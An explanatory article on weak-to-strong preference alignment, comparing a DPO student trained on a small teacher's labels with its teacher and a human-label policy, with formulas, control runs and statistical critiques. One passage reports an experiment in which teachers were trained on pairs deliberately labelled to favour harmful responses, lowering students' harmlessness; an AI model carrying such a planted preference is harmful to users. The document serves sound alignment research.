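# Comparing a weakly aligned policy with its teacher and with a policy trained on human labels

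## What is being compared: the weak teacher, its student and the policy trained on human labels

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to favour some responses over others. Usually, human annotators read two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, and a training algorithm then shifts the model towards the responses they marked. Because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, researchers have tried using a small language model to label responses for a larger one. The small model is the weak teacher, and the larger model that trains on its labels is the weakly aligned student. To find out whether this works, researchers compare the student with the weak teacher and with a human-label-trained policy, which has the student's size and design and trains on the same pairs of responses with labels from people.

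### Policies, preference pairs and rewards

A policy is a language model viewed as a rule that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$. The model produces a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. This product is tiny for a long response, so the formulas below use logarithms.

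A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. Many experiments take their pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowd workers judged which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, print a pair whose prompt asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. One response suggests kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The other asks whether the user means health benefits or nutrients. Many readers will find it odd that the human label favours the second response.

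To fit a model to such choices, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% with a lead of one point, and about 95% with a lead of three. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. The model also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single reward scale, so it treats a real disagreement between two annotators as noise.

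Preference training rarely starts from a raw pretrained model. Developers first apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good example responses. The result is the starting model. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they next train a reward model: a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Its training loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss shrinks as the reward model scores chosen responses further above rejected ones. Finally a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

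$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over responses that the policy generates, and $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable parameters. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over responses drawn from $\pi_\theta$, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Without that penalty, the policy could drift into text on which the reward model's scores mean little.

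### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

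where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ exactly would take a sum over every possible response, and even estimating it is expensive. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the term cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences in terms of policies alone, and training can fit it directly:

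$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is now over the preference pairs in the dataset. The fraction for $y_c$ measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since training began, and the fraction for $y_r$ does the same for the rejected response. The factor $\beta$ scales both, $\sigma$ turns their difference into the probability of the observed label, and the minus sign turns a high probability into a low loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty still enters implicitly through the reference model.

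Suppose $\beta = 0.1$. Training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response from −45 to −40 and lowered that of the rejected one from −48 to −50. The log-ratios are 5 and −2, so the term in brackets is 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.67, which gives a loss of about 0.40. The next training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

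Each of the two scaled log-ratios is an implicit reward, written here as a difference between log-probabilities:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Any policy trained with DPO can therefore be used to judge other models' responses, and the weak teacher's labelling depends on this. The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model, so a response can have a high implicit reward even if the policy would almost never write it. The implicit reward also leaves out a term that depends only on the prompt, which Rafailov and colleagues prove can be dropped. As a result, implicit rewards can rank two responses to the same prompt but can't be used to compare responses to different prompts.

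### Tao and Li's pipeline

In a study that first appeared in 2024, Tao and Li use DPO for every model they compare. They start with the 112,000 training pairs and 12,500 test pairs of HH-RLHF and drop those longer than 512 tokens, leaving about 100,000 and 11,000. They then split the training pairs at random into two sets, keeping the human labels in one and setting them aside in the other, which they treat as unlabelled. The scores from the main runs match those of the half-labelled setting in a separate test that varies the proportion of labelled pairs, down to one in sixteen, so the main runs appear to use an even split.

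The weak teacher is OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model and the smallest in a family of open language models that Meta released in 2022. Tao and Li fine-tune it on the human-chosen responses in the labelled set to produce the teacher's own starting model, which they then train with DPO on the same set. For every pair in the unlabelled set, they compute the teacher's implicit reward for both responses and mark the one with the higher reward as chosen. A pair with nearly equal rewards counts as much as one with a large difference.

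The students are larger OPT models with 1.3, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, about ten to a hundred times the teacher's size. Other runs use Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which come from different developers. Each student goes through supervised fine-tuning on the responses the teacher chose, then DPO on the teacher's labels. The student learns only which of two texts the teacher ranked higher, and the teacher wrote neither, so the student gets less information from the teacher than in the usual kind of distillation, where a student imitates a teacher's outputs.

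For the last model, Tao and Li use DPO again to train a model of the same size on the same pairs, with the original human labels restored. They describe the two policies as differing only in the source of the feedback. However, that source can affect both the fine-tuning before DPO and DPO itself. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, follow the same setup and state that they fine-tune the student on teacher-chosen responses and the human-label-trained policy on human-chosen ones. Their two policies therefore start DPO from different models, and separating the effect of the labels from that of the starting model takes further control runs.

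A pipeline like this replaces only part of the human labelling. The weak teacher learned its preferences from crowd workers' labels, on prompts from the same dataset as those it later labels, so its labels are not independent of the human ones. If the crowd workers tended to reward a confident tone, the teacher could learn to reward it too, and both the student and the policy trained on human labels would adopt that tone. Comparing the two policies could not reveal this shared bias. A tie between them is evidence that little was lost by training through the teacher, at least on the measure used, but it is not evidence that the crowd workers' labels expressed the right preferences.

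It is uncertain how much of the human labelling reaches the student through the teacher. In Tao and Li's main setting, the teacher's labels match the human ones on 60.6% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Afzali and colleagues trained an OPT-125M teacher by the same method and got 52.1%. They used 30% of the data for the teacher and made five passes over it, where Tao and Li made one, so the gap has no single explanation. At 52.1%, the teacher's labels carry very little information about the crowd workers' individual choices. If a student trained on such labels still performs well, that is probably due in large part to something else, such as supervised fine-tuning or what the student already knew from pretraining. When Afzali and colleagues trained the same small model as an ordinary reward model, which outputs a single number, the match rose to 63.8%. A poor match therefore need not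 mean that the teacher is too small, because how it learned to judge also matters.

### Where the setup came from

The three-model design goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). Unlike Tao and Li, they wanted an analogy for a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model in place of the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a third model, as large as the student, on correct labels to serve as the ceiling. All three models came from the GPT-4 family, and the tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles and predicting human preferences in the data used for ChatGPT's reward models.

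To express the result as one number they defined performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If a weak supervisor has 60% accuracy, its student 66% and the ceiling is 75%, the student has recovered 6 of the 15 points, a PGR of 0.4. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matches the ceiling. Burns and colleagues found positive values in almost every setting they tested. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On reward modelling, the task closest to preference training, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

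That figure is for reward models, which score text. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against those reward models, so their experiments do not show what such a policy would have written.

### Why accuracy is not enough for generated text

Accuracy works where each input has one right answer, but an open question such as the one about vegetables has many acceptable responses. A researcher can still compute an accuracy for a DPO-trained policy by checking how often its implicit reward is higher for the response that people preferred in held-out pairs. But this tests how well the policy ranks two existing texts, which can differ from how well it writes. In the worked example above, the log-ratios of 5 and −2 gave a difference of 0.7. Log-ratios of −2 and −9 give the same difference and the same loss, although the policy is then less likely to write the preferred response than it was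 before training.

The labels also complicate the comparison. On the vegetable question, Tao and Li's teacher chose the list of vegetables, which counts as an error when accuracy is measured against the human labels. Tao and Li argue from such cases that human preferences are noisy and that accuracy on the preference test set is "a questionable metric". They instead evaluate responses written by the policies, mainly with a separate reward model, and report that the student matches or beats the policy trained on human labels. They present this as a challenge to Burns and colleagues, but the results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies used different measures, models and data. A student may well predict crowd workers' choices less accurately than the policy trained on human labels and still write responses that score as high.

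PGR is also poorly suited to this setting because it requires a ceiling clearly above the weak supervisor, and a policy trained on noisy human labels is not guaranteed to provide one. If the weak supervisor scores 62, the ceiling 64 and the student 65, PGR is 1.5, and a one-point measurement error in the student's score changes it by 0.5. The policy trained on human labels is better treated as a point of comparison than as an upper limit.

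Three questions then need separate answers. The first is whether the student copied the teacher, which requires comparing those two models, above all on cases where the teacher's judgement departs from people's. The second is whether the student is as good as the policy trained on human labels, which depends on the responses both write and on who or what judges them. The third is whether the student holds the intended values, meaning dispositions to favour some outcomes or conduct over others that persist when wording, format and setting change. Suppose that both sets of labels mostly taught the two larger policies to write longer answers in a warmer tone. The student would then write far better than its teacher and tie with the policy trained on human labels, but these results would not show whether either policy declines to help a user deceive an elderly relative when the request comes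 in an unfamiliar form.

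## Which control models to train before comparing

Suppose the student's responses score as high as those of the policy trained on human labels, and both score well above the weak teacher's. The teacher may have passed on the crowd workers' preferences, but the same scores could arise if supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement, or if random labels would have worked as well. The teacher might also score lower simply because it is small. To distinguish these explanations, we need to train controls, which are models that each repeat the experiment with one component removed or changed.

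A single control can change how a result is interpreted. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the usual weak supervisor, student and ceiling models. They then try to improve the student by replacing the weak label with the strong model's own answer wherever that model probably knows it. To predict what it knows, the student also trains on questions from ARC, a separate dataset with correct answers. This method raised accuracy on the science questions of SciQ from 88.1% to 90.6%. A control that had the extra ARC training but kept every weak label reached 90.0%, so about three-quarters of the gain came from the extra training. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, the share was a little over a third.

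### What each control rules out

The easiest control to add is the starting model, which already exists and only has to answer the same test prompts. If it scores nearly as high as the student, the preference labels contributed little. Tao and Li measure gains from an earlier stage, the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. Their OPT-1.3B student has a mean gold reward of 4.84, compared with about 2.2 for the pretrained model. Gold reward is the score from a separate, larger reward model that stands in for human judges. The gain of about 2.6 includes whatever supervised fine-tuning added, and they give no score for the model after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training.

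A student trained on random labels tests whether the content of the labels matters. Let $d$ be the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. If the labels on a group of similar pairs are right with probability $p$, and the errors are random, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$. With random labels, $p = 0.5$ and the best value of $d$ is zero, so training favours neither response. When 60.6% of the labels are right, the best value is about 0.43, which moves the policy slightly towards the responses people preferred. When every label is flipped, $p = 0$, and the loss keeps falling as the policy moves further towards the responses people rejected.

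If a student trained on random labels scores as well as the weakly aligned one, the teacher's labels can't be why the weakly aligned student did well. A student trained on flipped labels is more useful for checking the evaluation. If it also scores well, the evaluator is probably rewarding something that both responses in a pair share, such as the format of a helpful reply.

Two policies trained on identical human labels will also differ, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes those choices, so training a second policy on the same labels with a new seed shows how closely two such policies agree. If they prefer the same response on 85% of held-out pairs, a student that agrees with one of them on 83% is almost as close to it as a rerun would be. The student's 83% should therefore be compared with 85% rather than 100%. Tao and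 Li repeated their main comparison on five random splits of the data, but a new split changes the teacher and the training pairs as well as the seed.

The results of Afzali and colleagues, who mostly report single runs, show why a rerun is needed. They measure gold reward accuracy, the share of prompts on which a gold reward model scores the trained policy's response above its starting model's. For an OPT-1.3B policy trained on human labels from HH-RLHF, they report 71.5% in one table and 64.4% in another, without explaining the difference. The policy beats a student trained on plain teacher labels in the first table (66.7%) but loses to another such student in the second (65.9%). The seven-point change in the human-label policy cannot come from the two students' teachers being trained by different methods, because that policy never used a teacher.

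The student's lead over its teacher needs a different control, since a model ten or a hundred times larger would probably write better whatever labels it had. This control is to train a teacher-size policy and a student-size policy on the teacher's labels, then do the same with human labels. If going from small to large adds as much under the teacher's labels as under human labels, the student's lead is mostly an effect of size. The weak teacher cannot serve as the small policy trained on human labels, because it learned from different pairs.

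Tao and Li varied the size of the teacher instead. An OPT-1.3B student scored roughly the same with labels from OPT-1.3B, Llama-3-8B or GPT-4 as with labels from OPT-125M. A teacher as large as the student did about as well as one a tenth of the size, which suggests that the difference in size has little to do with the result. With labels from two other small teachers, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M, the student scored 4.55 and 4.87 respectively. The policy trained on human labels scored 4.63, so whether the student "outperforms human feedback" at this size depends on which small model supplied the labels.

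Training the large policy directly on the human labels used to train the teacher is also a useful control, because it tests whether the teacher was needed. Afzali and colleagues compared such a policy with a student trained using a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs on which the teacher is confident. The student did better at every split of the data they tried. When people had labelled a fifth of the pairs, though, the student also had four times as many pairs to learn from as the directly trained policy.

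### Same match rate, different errors

The most informative controls in Tao and Li's study change the labels and keep the student the same. They split the teacher-labelled pairs into those where the teacher's label matched the human one and those where it contradicted it, then trained OPT-1.3B on each group separately, using the teacher's labels. For comparison, they drew two random subsets of the same sizes as these groups, and gave the first human labels and the second flipped human labels. Combining the two random subsets produced a full-size set with random errors at exactly the teacher's rate.

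| Labels used for training | Share of the pairs | Match with human labels | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Teacher, all | 100% | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human with random errors | 100% | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Teacher, matching only | 60.6% | 100% | 4.78 |
| Human, random pairs | 60.6% | 100% | 4.57 |
| Teacher, contradicting only | 39.4% | 0% | 4.01 |
| Flipped human, random pairs | 39.4% | 0% | 1.53 |

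The teacher's errors are not random. Its labels disagree with human labels as often as the randomly corrupted ones do, yet the students trained on the two sets score 0.93 points apart. The gap is larger when every training label contradicts the human one. The student trained on the teacher's contradictions scored 4.01, while the student trained on random flips scored 1.53, which is below the untuned model's score.

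The match rate also does not predict the student's score. A student trained on labels that always contradicted people scored slightly higher than one trained on randomly corrupted labels that agreed with people 60.6% of the time (4.01 against 3.91), and the first student had fewer than half as many training pairs.

Comparisons between sets of different sizes need more care. Training on all the teacher's labels gave 4.84, and training on only the matching ones gave 4.78. The difference could come from the contradicting labels or from the amount of training, because removing those labels also removed two-fifths of the pairs and, since Tao and Li make only one pass over the data, two-fifths of the training steps. Size alone seems to matter little down to 60.6% of the pairs, where human labels on a random subset still gave 4.57. Tao and Li did not train a policy on correct labels for only 39.4%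 of the pairs, so it is unclear how much of the 4.01 from the contradicting labels alone reflects a smaller set and how much reflects worse labels.

Average gold rewards for the responses in the dataset help to explain the pattern. On pairs where teacher and people agree, the chosen response scores 2.27 points above the rejected one. Where they disagree, the teacher's choice scores only 0.36 below the human one, and in 44.3% of these pairs it scores higher. Over the whole set, the teacher's choices lead by

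$$0.606 \times 2.27 - 0.394 \times 0.36 \approx 1.23$$

The human choices lead by 1.52. Random errors at the same rate would shrink that lead to $(0.606 - 0.394) \times 1.52$, or about 0.32. By this measure, the teacher's labels keep four-fifths of the quality difference in the human labels, while labels with random errors would keep one-fifth.

Tao and Li found further signs that the disputed pairs are close calls. They took 100 pairs on which the teacher and people agreed and 100 on which the two disagreed, and asked GPT-4 ten times per pair which response was better. The majority answer's average share was 0.84 for the agreed pairs and 0.66 for the disputed ones, where the lowest possible share is 0.5. GPT-4 split five to five on one disputed pair, about whether to wear a life jacket while snorkelling.

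Preference pairs about serious matters can still be close calls. In one pair that Afzali and colleagues print, a user asks how to hack into someone's bank account, and both responses offer help with fraud. Their teacher disagreed with the human label but had almost no confidence in its choice, so counting this as an error tells us little about the teacher's quality. A label on such a pair, whether from a human or the teacher, can't teach a student to refuse, because neither response is a refusal.

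One weakness in the explanation is that the same gold reward model scored both the training responses and the students' responses. If it shares a bias with the teacher, such as a preference for longer answers, the teacher's errors will look harmless and the student's responses will look good for the same reason. Another weakness is that the student trained only on contradictions scored 1.79 points above the untuned model. The chosen responses in its training pairs had lower gold rewards on average than the rejected ones, so DPO should, if anything, have lowered its score. The likely cause of the gain is supervised fine-tuning, since even the responses that the teacher wrongly chose average 5.17, far above the untuned model's responses. Scoring the model after supervised fine-tuning but before DPO would have tested this.

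Random errors seem less harmful than a weak model's errors in the classification experiments of Burns and colleagues. They made several sets of synthetic labels with the weak model's error rate, placing the errors on random examples, on those where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or on those it confidently got right. Students differed widely even though the labels were equally accurate. Generalisation often improved throughout training when the errors were random, because students picked up the signal without learning the errors. Students trained on a weak model's labels often improved at first but then began to reproduce its mistakes.

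The two findings are compatible. A weak model's errors follow patterns that a student can learn, and learning them lowers accuracy when each question has a right answer. In Tao and Li's data, these errors fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, so learning them lowers gold reward only slightly. Random errors also flip the labels on pairs where one response is clearly better.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a small theoretical example of why a supervisor's error rate can't determine its student's. It treats the student as a filter that can represent some patterns of error and not others. In two hypothetical cases, the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the supervisor's largest errors follow a pattern the student can represent, because it can't learn them otherwise. The example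 concerns numerical prediction, so its figures shouldn't be read as forecasts for DPO, but it shows that the match rate leaves out something about the student as well as the teacher.

### Two starting models instead of one

The source of each policy's labels also determined the responses used for its supervised fine-tuning, so a difference between the finished policies could come from supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both.

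Tao and Li provide a partial test. When they skipped supervised fine-tuning and began DPO from the same pretrained OPT-1.3B, the student scored 3.83 and the policy trained on human labels scored 3.77. With fine-tuning, the scores were 4.84 and 4.63. The two policies therefore score about the same even without the confound from fine-tuning, but the student's lead shrinks from 0.21 to 0.06. Fine-tuning on the teacher's choices seems to have helped slightly more than fine-tuning on the human ones. It is doubtful that better text explains the lead, because the human-chosen responses have the higher average gold reward (5.77 against 5.63). A difference this small could also be noise.

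Skipping fine-tuning also changes what is being studied, since both policies lose about a point and no developer would release them in that state. A fuller test would train four policies, one for each combination of starting model and DPO labels. If policies that share a starting model score alike whatever their DPO labels, the difference between the original policies came from imitation. A design that needs less training starts both policies from one model, fine-tuned on human-chosen responses from the set that trained the teacher. This removes the difference in starting models and uses none of the pairs whose labels are being compared.

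The problem is worse when the measure also depends on the starting model. Afzali and colleagues compute gold reward accuracy against each policy's own starting model, so the student and the policy trained on human labels have different baselines. They point out that larger models can get lower values because a strong baseline leaves less room to improve. The same can happen with two models of equal size. If fine-tuning on human-chosen responses gives the better starting model, the policy built on it can write responses as good as the student's and still get a lower gold reward accuracy.

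### The teacher's own accuracy

Interpreting any of these controls requires knowing how often the teacher agrees with people, and that rate varies more than the teacher's size would suggest. Tao and Li's teacher reached 60.6%, while Afzali and colleagues' OPT-125M teachers reached 52.1% with DPO and 63.8% as a reward model. Their Qwen2.5-0.5B teachers, which are four times larger, reached 52.6% and 63.2%. Accuracy therefore differed by about 11 points between training methods but by less than one point between models.

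Their appendices do not explain the gap to 60.6%, but they make one explanation, the smaller share of data used to train the teacher, less likely. When Afzali and colleagues varied this share for a teacher trained as a reward model, accuracy was 61.9% at 30% of the data and 62.2% at 50%. Unless DPO needs far more data than reward modelling, the smaller share can't account for eight points. (The 61.9% also differs from the 63.8% they report for a similar teacher, so a difference of two points between papers means little.)

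The scoring rule is a more likely explanation for the teacher's 52.1% accuracy. In an appendix, Afzali and colleagues define the teacher's labels by the implicit reward, but their accuracy formula in the main text compares the raw probabilities of the two responses. Raw probability falls with every added token. At an average log-probability of −2 per token, a 20-token response scores −40 and a 60-token response scores −120, so the shorter response nearly always scores higher. Dividing by the starting model's probability, as the implicit reward does, removes most of this effect. If the measurement followed the formula in the main text, 52.1% understates how much the teacher had learned.

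The learning rates differ, as does the number of passes over the data. Afzali and colleagues list $10^{-5}$ for the teacher, while Tao and Li used $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for DPO. The data mixture may also matter. The DPO-trained teacher reached 56.3% on the harmlessness subset alone and 55.4% on the helpfulness subset alone, but only 52.1% on the two together. A refusal is often the better response in the harmlessness subset and the worse one in the helpfulness subset, and a very small model may struggle to learn when to refuse.

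Leaving out a control model's score can reverse how a result is read. In Afzali and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on plain teacher labels had a gold reward accuracy of 81.4%, compared with 78.8% for the policy trained on human labels. This comparison alone doesn't show that a small model can replace crowd workers, because the teacher agreed with the crowd workers on only 52.6% of pairs. Either the teacher's errors fell almost entirely on close calls, or the score depends little on the labels. A student trained on random labels would help distinguish these explanations, but Afzali and colleagues do not report one.

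Another experiment by Afzali and colleagues shows that the teacher's labels can matter a good deal. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B teachers on helpfulness data mixed with pairs deliberately labelled to favour a harmful response. As the share of these pairs rose from 5% to 20%, the gold reward accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter student on harmlessness prompts fell from 70.1% to 62.2%. An overall match rate could hide such a bias, because agreement on ordinary helpfulness questions can offset a consistent preference for harmful answers on a minority of prompts. Researchers should therefore report the teacher's accuracy separately for each kind of prompt, on the pairs the student trains on, and state the rule used to turn the teacher's probabilities into labels.

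## Scoring the policies with a reward model

Most of the scores quoted so far came from a gold reward model. Tao and Li use one because paying people to rate every policy's responses would cost far more. However, small differences between the model's scores are hard to interpret.

### From held-out prompts to a score

Researchers start with prompts that none of the policies saw in training. Each policy generates a response to every prompt under the same sampling settings, because a lower token cap for one policy could cut off more of its responses mid-sentence. Tao and Li cap responses at 256 tokens and set the temperature, which controls how often a policy picks a less likely token, to 0.7. The gold model then scores each response.

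Let $y_i^S$ be the student's response to prompt $x_i$, $y_i^H$ the response of the policy trained on human labels, and $r_g$ the gold model's score. The difference on that prompt is

$$d_i = r_g(x_i, y_i^S) - r_g(x_i, y_i^H)$$

Researchers can report the mean of $d_i$ over all prompts, which equals the difference between the policies' mean scores, or the share of prompts on which $d_i$ is positive. The two measures can give different winners. If a student scores 0.1 higher than the other policy on nine prompts and 5 lower on the tenth, it wins 90% of the prompts, but its mean difference is −0.41. Reporting both shows whether a few extreme scores produced the result.

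### What a point of reward is worth

A gold model usually learns with the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so training does not fix the absolute level of the model's scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that differences between rewards predict preferences, but a reward's absolute value has no probabilistic meaning. We can therefore interpret a mean score of 4.84 only by comparing it with another policy's mean score on the same prompts.

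In theory, the difference between two scores can be converted into a probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.21 on a prompt gives the higher-scoring response a 55% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.71 gives it 67%. In practice, gold models can be very overconfident. Afzali and colleagues print two answers to a question about keeping a nature journal. One gives brief advice and scores 15.44, while the other asks the user several questions and scores −7.88. Taken literally, the 23-point gap means odds of more than ten billion to one, which no panel of readers could justify. Tao and Li used a different gold model, so points from the two models can't be compared.

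The prompt also affects the score, often more than the response does. Tao and Li print four pairs of responses with their gold rewards:

| Prompt | Teacher's choice | Human choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy vegetables | 6.82 | 3.25 | 3.57 |
| How a pacemaker works | 11.99 | 11.76 | 0.23 |
| Why ladybirds are lucky | 4.97 | 3.19 | 1.78 |
| How a smart grid works | 2.38 | 1.07 | 1.31 |

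Suppose that two policies had written these two columns. The mean difference would be 1.72. If we treat the columns as separate samples, the standard error of that difference is about 3.1, because scores range from 1 to 12 across prompts. If we take the difference on each prompt first, the standard error falls to about 0.7. Pairing removes the variation that the two policies share. (Tao and Li chose these examples to show the teacher's choice scoring higher, so they illustrate the arithmetic and not the teacher's quality.)

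### Is the student ahead of the policy trained on human labels?

On OPT-1.3B, the student has a mean gold reward of 4.84, compared with 4.63 for the policy trained on human labels. On Mistral-7B, a stronger model from a different developer, the scores are 7.90 and 7.19. Tao and Li repeated the evaluation with two other gold models, and the student again scored higher. When Mistral-7B was trained on labels from GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M instead, it scored 7.27 and 8.01, which are also above 7.19. However, all three Mistral-7B comparisons use the same run of the human-label policy, so if that run scored low by chance, the student would appear better in all three.

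To test how much chance matters, Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B again on five random splits of the data. The student averaged 4.81 and the policy trained on human labels 4.67, with variances that they give as 0.12 and 0.14. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12}{5} + \frac{0.14}{5}} \approx 0.23$$

The student's lead of 0.14 is only 0.6 standard errors, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

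Researchers sometimes write "variance" when they mean standard deviation. If 0.12 and 0.14 are standard deviations, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12^2}{5} + \frac{0.14^2}{5}} \approx 0.08$$

and the lead is about 1.7 standard errors. With five runs on each side, it would have to exceed 2.3 to reach the usual 5% threshold, so the lead is still not significant.

Both calculations treat the ten scores as independent, although the two policies in each run share a split and could be paired. A paired test would find the lead significant only if the correlation between the two policies' scores across splits exceeded about 0.95 (if the published figures are variances) or about 0.63 (if they are standard deviations). Running that test requires the five differences, but Tao and Li publish only the averages.

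On the variance reading, the repeated runs give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.7 for the student's lead. Even at the bottom of that range, the student would lose only about a sixth of the 2.4 points that training with human labels added to the pretrained model. This is fairly good evidence that using the teacher's labels instead of people's lost little on this measure, but it doesn't support Tao and Li's conclusion that weak feedback can outperform human feedback.

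A large test set does not remove this uncertainty, because training the two models again could move each score by about 0.35, on the variance reading. If the differences on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 3, then 11,000 prompts would give a standard error of about 0.03. A lead of 0.21 would be about seven times that, but this standard error applies only to the two particular models tested.

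### Gold reward accuracy and confidence weighting

Gold reward accuracy avoids the problem of units by counting wins. For a trained policy $\pi_\theta$ and its own starting model, it is

$$\mathrm{GRA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r_g(x_i, y_i^{\theta}) > r_g(x_i, y_i^{\text{start}})\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the trained policy's response scores higher and 0 otherwise. A value of 50% means that preference training made no difference on balance, and a lower value means that the gold model more often prefers the starting model.

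Counting wins ignores their size, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 20. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that top reward models are oversensitive and give different scores to equally good answers, so a small lead may not mean that one answer is better. The paper rescales the rewards for each prompt and treats rewards within a small tolerance of each other as equal. Applying the same rule to gold reward accuracy would turn very small leads into ties.

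Afzali and colleagues use this measure to test a method they call confidence-weighted preference optimisation. They first train the small teacher as an ordinary reward model on 30% of the human-labelled pairs, and then have it score both responses in each remaining pair. The response with the higher score becomes the preferred one. If the teacher's scores for the preferred and rejected responses differ by $\Delta$, the pair gets the weight

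$$C = 2\big(\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5\big)$$

which multiplies its DPO loss. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, a gap of 1 gives 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. Pairs that the teacher can barely separate have almost no effect on the student. The idea came from an experiment in which students trained only on the teacher's most confident 30% of labels did better than students trained on all of them.

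The table gives gold reward accuracy for the OPT students at each size and the average over four Qwen students. "Plain" students use Tao and Li's method, which trains the teacher with DPO and weights every pair equally.

| Student | HH-RLHF: human labels | Plain | Weighted | TL;DR: human labels | Plain | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 71.5 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 53.7 | 44.7 | 59.5 |
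| OPT-2.7B | 55.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 56.1 | 62.8 | 67.6 | 57.5 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| OPT-13B | 56.9 | 56.7 | 61.3 | 57.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen average | 67.3 | 68.1 | 73.1 | 58.1 | 58.7 | 63.4 |

Across the two datasets and eight models, the weighted student beats the policy trained on human labels in 14 of 16 comparisons, and the plain student does so in 8. The weighted method changes both how the teacher learns and the weight of each pair, so the comparison with plain students does not show how much the weights contributed.

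Afzali and colleagues' main result is that a weighted student using only 20% of the human labels beat a policy trained on all of them, by 70.3% to 69.7%. That margin is too small to be strong evidence. In another of their comparisons on HH-RLHF, an OPT-1.3B student whose teacher used 30% of the labels scored 69.9%, while the policy trained on all the human labels scored 71.9%.

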